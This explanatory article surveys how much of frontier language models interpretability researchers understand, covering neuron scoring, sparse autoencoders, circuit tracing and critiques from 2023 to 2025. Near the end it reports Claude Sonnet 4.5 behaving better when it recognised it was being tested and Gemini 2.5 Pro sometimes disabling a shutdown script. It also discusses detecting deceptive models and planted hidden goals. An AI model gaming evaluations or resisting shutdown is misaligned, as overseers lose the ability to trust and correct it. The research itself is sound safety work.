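# What interpretability researchers say about how much of frontier models is understood

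## What counts as understanding a model, and the first measurements, 2023 to 2024

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers and from the weights, the values set in training that the arithmetic uses. Its researchers tend to be blunt about how far they have got. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, that "nobody understands how large language models work".

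Anthropic's engineers chose Claude's architecture, wrote the training procedure and can look up every weight. They can also rerun a computation and read each intermediate number, but they lack an account of what the numbers mean. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) explains that engineers can design, assess and fix a car from the specifications of its components, whereas people design only a neural network's training algorithm, and the resulting network does not divide into identifiable parts.

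So the claim means that no one can translate the numbers into concepts and then the concepts into reasons for a particular output. It is harder to say how much translation would count as understanding. Someone might know what a part of the model responds to without knowing whether that part affects the answer, and might know both for a thousand parts while millions remain unexamined. The measurements from 2023 and 2024 are mostly of what parts respond to. They were made on different models, and few were made on frontier models, the most capable at a given date.

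### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is a unit inside the model that outputs one number for each token. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the four words "The old dog barked". Those outputs are its activations, though researchers also use the word for the whole list of numbers a layer produces. After seeing similar outputs on enough sentences about dogs, a reader might guess that the neuron responds to dogs.

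If every neuron had one job, interpreting a model would mostly mean labelling its neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this ideal for an image model, where one neuron would fire only for the color red and another only for a left-facing curve. In real networks, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

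Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually spread over many neurons, that they take to represent one concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature becomes active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on a picture of it.

The usual explanation for why a network spreads its concepts out in this way is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, a toy model with two neurons could store three concepts by representing "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1) and "poetry" as (1, 1). Both neurons are then polysemantic, since the first responds to cats and poetry and the second to cars and poetry. A text about a cat and a car also produces (1, 1), so the model can't distinguish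 it from poetry, but if such texts are rare, the model can store the third concept with little confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that small networks trained on artificial data do overlap features when each feature occurs rarely, and that this causes "interference" of the kind in the example. These results don't settle whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real models, and a 2026 re-examination of neurons disputes that it does.

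### OpenAI's scores for the neurons of GPT-2

The first large attempt to measure how much of a model is understood was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published in May 2023. Labelling neurons by hand is slow, so the team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the 20 on which it fired most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts with the neuron's activation marked at each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about dogs". Then, using only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

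The dog neuron, whose real activations were 0, 0, 8 and 2, illustrates the calculation. If GPT-4, given only the description "words about dogs", predicts 0, 1, 9 and 1, the real values average 2.5 and the predictions 2.75. Multiplying each real value's difference from its average by the matching prediction's difference from its own average, then adding the four products, gives 46.5. Dividing that by about 47.6, the square root of 43 × 52.75 (the sums of the squared differences for the real values and the predictions), gives a correlation of 0.98. Perfect agreement would give 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the real values would give 0.

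OpenAI used a score of 0.8 as the mark of a well-explained neuron. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the neuron's variation that the predictions account for. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the predictions account for 64% of the variation and leave 36% unexplained, even on the texts used for scoring.

Few neurons scored that high. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that "over 1,000" of them, or about 0.33%, scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started the project, later gave a figure of about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. The typical score was far lower. Neurons in layer 10, which the team used for a comparison, averaged 0.147, and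 an explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of a neuron's variation.

The layer 10 comparison also gave some reason to think that the neuron might be the wrong thing to explain. The team searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the ones it found had an average score of 0.718. Because the search selected directions for their high scores, this average is weak evidence of how much of the layer they cover.

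OpenAI acknowledged the method's limits. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. A short phrase may be unable to describe a neuron that represents many concepts, or one that represents a concept for which people have no word. The explanations also cover only which text makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model produce a capital letter or count sentences, and its explanation would get the same score in both cases. The method also did not explain the mechanism that makes the neuron fire, so a good explanation could fail on unfamiliar text. The company wrote that it had "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

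Huang and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring explanations by sampling 300 neurons whose explanations had scored 0.8 or above and building new test sentences for each. The neurons fired 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted the explanation, and the explanation covered the cause 50% of the time when a neuron fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 did not go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

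The score could miss errors in an explanation because it used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the explanation is half wrong, but a random excerpt hardly ever contains "2001", so the error almost never shows up. Bills and colleagues had noticed a real case in which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well for a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

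Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no causal effect. The labels could still be right, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one does nothing. In that case, though, a list of labelled neurons would not explain the model's behaviour. The original paper did include a causal test, which replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in its output. This test took a lot of compute, and the team mostly relied on correlation.

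None of this work measured a frontier model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its XL version has 1.5 billion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of publication, in *9th May 2023*, that OpenAI had applied GPT-4 to its "much older" model. The work gives no score for GPT-4's own neurons, but scores dropped sharply as the model under study grew, which suggested that GPT-4's would have been lower.

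### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts overlap across neurons, the obvious next step is to pull them apart. The tool that most groups adopted is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic used. Call the list of activations for one token x. The SAE's copy of it, x̂, is

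x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here F is the number of features in the SAE, often millions. Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers that says which activations go up or down when the concept is present. Each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this token, either zero or a positive number, and b is a constant list. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns the directions by making the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average over a great many tokens:

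loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·( f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)·‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)·‖d_F‖ )

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the copy. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and the number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that the activations in the two-neuron toy model are (5, 5). The SAE could copy them perfectly as "cat" at strength 5 plus "car" at strength 5, with a penalty of 10λ. It could also copy them perfectly as "poetry" at strength 5, with a penalty of about 7.1λ, because the direction (1, 1) has length 1.41. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to use "poetry", which is usually correct if cats and cars rarely appear together.

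With real models the copy is never perfect. The difference between x and x̂, called the reconstruction error, gave researchers a second measure of what they did not understand. Unlike the neuron scores, which measured how well a description fits one part of the model, it measures how much of the model's activity the list of features leaves out, whether or not anyone can describe those features.

A low error does not by itself mean understanding. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an SAE with unlimited features could copy every activation perfectly using a single feature per token, but it would then have one entry for each possible state and no structure worth studying. Templeton and colleagues report a related problem with λ. Raising it gives fewer active features but a worse copy, and they had no principled way to choose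 between the two. A large error is easier to interpret, because the SAE's features cannot account for what the copy leaves out.

### The results on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Earlier SAEs had worked on small models, including one with a single layer. In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published SAEs for models in public use.

OpenAI's sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 16 million features and covered one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. To measure what it missed, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 as usual up to that layer, replaced the activations there with the SAE's copy, and ran the remaining layers on the copy. GPT-4's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI described this to the public as "roughly 10x less compute".

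The same SAE scores 98.2% on another common measure, the share of the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero that is avoided by using the SAE's copy instead. Zeroing the layer ruins the model, so even a poor copy avoids most of the damage, which is why Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training compute. Neither number measures how much of GPT-4 anyone understood. The 98.2% is close to meaningless without its baseline, and the 10% probably sounds worse than it is, because a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute would still be quite capable.

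Many of the 16 million features activated with no clear pattern, and a large fraction of the activations that the team sampled did not fit a single concept. Gao and colleagues tried to measure interpretability and prediction together by testing how well a model would predict text if it could use only the explained part of each feature. They ran the test on GPT-2 small, using simple word patterns as explanations. This predicted text better than a weak baseline that used pairs of adjacent tokens. They did not report the test for GPT-4.

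Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time, so again not its strongest. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. It is unclear what that remainder contained. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, in which case no SAE, however large, would eliminate all of the error.

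The evidence that the features meant something was better than it had been for neurons. The team had the larger Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activations, and its predictions were clearly more accurate for the features. The team could also change Sonnet's behaviour by forcing a feature on. Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was held at ten times its normal maximum, and it made up an error message for correct code when a feature for programming errors was turned up. Huang and colleagues had looked for this sort of causal effect in single neurons and not found it, although the Sonnet experiments covered selected features and used unnaturally strong settings.

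The labels fit weak activations less well than strong ones, a familiar problem. Claude 3 Opus judged that strong activations of the bridge feature matched its label, but that weak ones tended to occur on text about other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reader's notes, goes further and argues that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations have the most effect on what the model does. That seems right for steering a model, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to know what all the activity in a layer means.

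Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with around a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million, because roughly 65% of its 34 million features never activated in a test on 10 million tokens. The SAE may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

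Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found "anywhere near" all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They had no estimate of the total and were not sure that counting features was the right way to think about it. OpenAI guessed that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Anthropic reckoned that finding all of a model's features with 2024 methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

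Even a full list of features would have covered only part of what Anthropic's information sheet says nobody understands. An SAE shows which concepts are active at one point in the network. When Anthropic announced the Sonnet results, it wrote that knowing a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them". To learn that, researchers would have to find the circuits, the connected parts that turn some features into others and finally into an answer.

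## The field's list of open problems and the tracing of circuits in Claude, early 2025

In January 2025, before anyone had traced many circuits in a large commercial model, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out the obstacles facing the field. The review has 29 authors from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, so it is about as close to a collective statement as the field has. However, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the authors' views into one text, and individual authors need not share all of them. A journal published the review that September.

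Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Nobody could meet the first standard for a large language model in 2025, but Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature arguably met the second, for one narrow and not very useful purpose.

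### Splitting a network into parts and checking the descriptions

The review divides reverse engineering into three steps, all of which had serious gaps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

Polysemantic neurons are poor units for dividing a model into parts, and whole layers are no better. SAEs were the leading alternative, but they lose too much of a model's activity, as the GPT-4 result had shown, and are expensive to train on large models. They also assume that a model represents concepts as directions that add together, although much of a network's computation is nonlinear. A list of features also does not explain why some directions lie close together, which may matter to how the model uses them.

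Researchers might reduce the error with a better SAE and still not know whether it had found the right parts. Sharkey and colleagues argue that current methods of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they can't say what a perfect method would find. No one has proved that networks work with only a few features at a time, which is an assumption behind SAEs.

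Researchers also need to check their descriptions, since a description of what a part does is only a hypothesis. People guess badly because networks often solve problems in ways that people don't. The review mentions image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network built like a language model learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms (a way of breaking a pattern into waves), and researchers worked out its method only afterwards. Researchers can test a description by using it to predict what the network will do, or by trying the method that produced it on a network whose workings they already know, but they have no known correct description of a commercial language model to check against.

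### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) gives reasons to distrust an explanation that merely looks right. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to their emotions. The researchers had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

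The equivalent for AI is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. The paper collects studies in which SAEs, circuit-finding methods and several other techniques still produced plausible explanations of such networks.

It also reports an experiment on an older language model called BERT. The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a chosen property from a model's activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used 1,000 sentences and repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the team could not statistically distinguish its score from those of the random copies at any layer. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can pick out "terrible" even if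 the network does nothing with its meaning.

The test that the paper proposes is simple. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number of them that score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none matches the real network. If seven do, p is about 0.08, which fails the usual threshold of 0.05. BERT's middle layers did still beat the random copies when the probes looked for parts of speech instead of sentiment, but by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline.

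*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Suppose a network has two circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who switches off only the first sees no change and may conclude that it does nothing, while someone who switches off only the second may conclude the same about that one. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since the two circuits may be equally simple.

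The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would say in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report their uncertainty, compare the result with random networks and, if several explanations fit, present all of them. This would make the ambiguity visible but would not remove it. To remove it, researchers would need more varied experiments on the network, and nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between the rival explanations.

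### How Anthropic traced circuits

In March 2025, between the review and the salmon paper, Anthropic published its attempt to get from features to circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, not its most capable one, though both papers call it a frontier model. The team also ran some tests on a small 18-layer research model.

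A layer in a model like Claude has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons, processes the information at each token. An SAE can't show how an MLP turns some features into others, so researchers use a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using only a few features at a time.

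Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For example, its imitation of the MLP output at layer 3 is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃·a₁ + D₂₃·a₂ + D₃₃·a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D₁₃ is a table of weights that turns them into a contribution to layer 3. Training works much as it does for an SAE, with the error summed over all layers. One advantage is that a concept the model repeats over several layers can appear as a single feature, which shortens the chain of steps.

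The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%.

The team then swapped the MLPs for the transcoder and called the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens and the original's mistakes, so the rate on ordinary text could be different. The 50% isn't a result about Claude, and Haiku's higher reconstruction error suggests that its replacement would do worse.

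A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues added error nodes for each prompt they studied. These nodes contain the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at each layer and token. They also fixed the attention patterns (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) at the values from the original model. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence of understanding, because the error nodes, which no one can interpret, supply whatever the features miss.

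From this the team built an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a weight. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If a "state" feature and an error node each contribute 0.5, the "Texas" feature receives 3 in total, and the one-sixth from the error node is unexplained. The contributions can be added this way only because the attention patterns are fixed.

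Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the nodes that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand and label each group. The graph describes the replacement, not Claude, so they also turn groups of features up or down in Claude itself and check whether the other features and the answer change as expected from the graph.

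### From Dallas to Austin

The clearest example starts with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. These and the Texas features both feed into features that promote saying "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct connections to the Austin features, which look like a memorised shortcut.

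The team then tested the graph in Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

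This is much better evidence than a plausible label, and a random network could not have passed the test, because it would not know any capitals. But the checks were fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues write that they usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. In their broader tests, the graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. They compared their transcoder with raw neurons and a simpler transcoder, but not with the random-network baseline that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later recommended.

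In another experiment, the researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it had written the first word of the next line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, artificially activating a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether Haiku had not planned the others or the transcoder had failed to detect the plan.

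### What the graphs left out

The researchers acknowledge that all of these are success stories. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, an informal judgement that they note is hard to quantify. They also chose the prompts, most of them short, rather than sampling what people ask Claude to do. Even in the successful cases, they write, the findings "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Making sense of the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work.

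Attention is probably the largest gap. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In one test, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show the interesting part, which is how the model picked out 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this, where their graphs were "essentially useless" because they did not explain attention.

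Error nodes can hide just as much. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This gap is worrying because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts. The graphs also show only active features, but a model sometimes answers a question because something has switched off the features that would make it decline.

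The features were often narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found many mistakes in their labels for arithmetic features, which they had based on examples of text, by checking the features on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No one can check most labels, such as "harmful request", in this way, and they are probably worse.

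### A forecast for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent results, especially those on circuits, had made him feel that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei thought that researchers had yet to find most of the concepts and circuits in models. He compared the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet with the "billion or more" concepts that even a small model might contain, so the share found would be about 3% at most. That figure is probably too high, since most features in the largest Sonnet SAE never activated in Anthropic's own test. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

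Amodei's goal doesn't require finding the rest. He had in mind a checkup like an MRI scan, which can show doctors a tumour even if they don't know how the brain works. Anthropic had already asked several teams to find a flaw that another team had planted in a model. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Still, finding one planted flaw that you know is there is far easier than reliably detecting most problems in a new model.

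It is also a forecast by the head of a company that was recruiting interpretability researchers and, as he wrote, hoped to gain a commercial advantage from their work. His longer-term prediction was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

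## Disappointing results and the dispute over complete understanding, 2025

In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its work on circuits, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its SAE research. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had released a large set for other researchers to use. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought producing this set had taken about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

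Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so the team could not tell how well its SAEs worked. It could measure reconstruction error, but Nanda said in the interview that a figure such as 90% of performance preserved is "kind of meaningless", because nobody knows whether detecting deception requires 90% or 99%. The team therefore compared SAEs with a simpler method on a task that people outside interpretability would care about.

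### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

The team trained classifiers to detect whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful. The classifiers used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters that was far from Google's strongest. The team trained them on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, where harmful requests were disguised in ways not found in the training prompts. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

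The simpler method was a linear probe, which adds up the layer's activations with a weight for each:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Here the x's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. An SAE probe uses the same formula with a handful of SAE features in place of the activations. If the SAE had a feature for harmful intent, that feature alone would be enough. The researchers expected the SAE probes to generalize better to unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use every activation may rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

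The linear probe generalised better than the SAE probes, although the team had expected the reverse. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 SAE features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but generalised worse than the linear probe to the unfamiliar set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, though the gap was usually small for probes with five or more features.

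Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the information the SAE failed to copy therefore helped to identify harmful requests.

The linear probe that scored 0.999 detected harmful requests from users, not harmful aims in the model, and nobody had yet had much chance to try to fool it. When the interviewer described it as detecting harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time, Nanda replied that people would be more impressed than they should be. The score also does not show how Gemma recognizes a harmful request or uses that information.

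Other groups found similar results. Smith and colleagues cite a parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a wide range of datasets. The SAE probes rarely did better, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong, or perhaps when there was little data. An Anthropic team found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when it combined each feature's activity across the whole prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes of this kind do not consistently beat a more elaborate ordinary probe.

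The implications for SAEs are less clear. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case an SAE could list the model's concepts correctly and still do poorly at this task. Or Gemma may have such a concept and the SAE missed it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the stronger objection that even a perfect SAE, with every feature understandable and nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on SAEs' disappointing results at removing knowledge from models and on the many flaws in SAEs themselves.

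Nanda described one of these flaws, feature absorption, in the 80,000 Hours interview. If a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant", the word "elephant" should activate both features. But an SAE's training penalises each active feature, and "elephant" already implies the letter, so the SAE may instead learn a feature for "starts with E, except elephant". This reduces the penalty but is not a concept anyone would recognise. A newer type of SAE had substantially reduced this problem, though not the others.

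Marks seems right about the probing experiment, but the wider record is harder to dismiss. If SAEs had broken models down into their real concepts, researchers should have found it easier to think of tasks where that helped. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them, though they did not call SAEs useless.

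SAEs remained useful mainly for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. An SAE feature for question marks separated the team's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. One of Nanda's favourite examples was Anthropic's planted-flaw exercise, in which a team with an SAE was the first to find the model's hidden goal. Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative even there.

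### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, Nanda published a personal essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, prompted partly by Amodei's essay from the month before. He was responding to an argument he had once believed, that researchers need interpretability to know whether they can trust a model. According to this argument, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its own activations would be much harder.

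Nanda accepted that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but he objected to holding them to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and to show that a model is not deceptive, researchers have to rule out deception in everything they have not explained. He asked whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

A commenter on Nanda's essay replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the "(tiny)" part of a model it was trying to explain. This estimate is informal and covers only small pieces that researchers had chosen to study, so the share of a whole model that is understood would be far lower.

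In the essay, Nanda still wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, alongside methods such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He was not very confident in his forecast. It assumed no major change in how people train or study models, and he felt unable to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

In the interview, Nanda gave a more concrete reason for doubting that anyone would fully understand a language model. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it may look up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone may also make "basketball" more likely, as may the fact that basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to include all of these small influences. Nanda compared this to knowing a person well enough to say that he is talking 1% faster because he slept half an hour less than usual. Robert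 Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

### The pragmatic position

By December 2025 this had become the DeepMind team's strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a move from ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain completely how a network works, to pragmatic interpretability, which accepts partial understanding and judges research by its success on concrete tasks. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach".

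One familiar reason is that models represent concepts in overlapping ways, sometimes across several layers. Another is that SAEs leave a reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away". The team adds that larger SAEs find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, which suggests that it contains more than interference between overlapping features. Experiments that switch off part of a model are also hard to interpret, because other parts may compensate. Models had also started to write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation of how a model produces its next token covered less and less of what it did.

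The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. In its view, interpretability has succeeded mostly on the legible part and made little progress on the rest. This would explain why researchers could trace the step from Dallas to Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and still say they had captured a small fraction of its mechanisms. The team offers this interpretation in a footnote and does not base its change of strategy on it. No one has measured how much of a frontier model falls into each part.

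The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, even though they understood little of what else was happening inside the model.

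Some of the work that the team now recommends needs no access to a model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is a good way to investigate a worrying incident, but it doesn't help answer how much of Gemini anyone understands. The team agrees that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in a similar way a year later.

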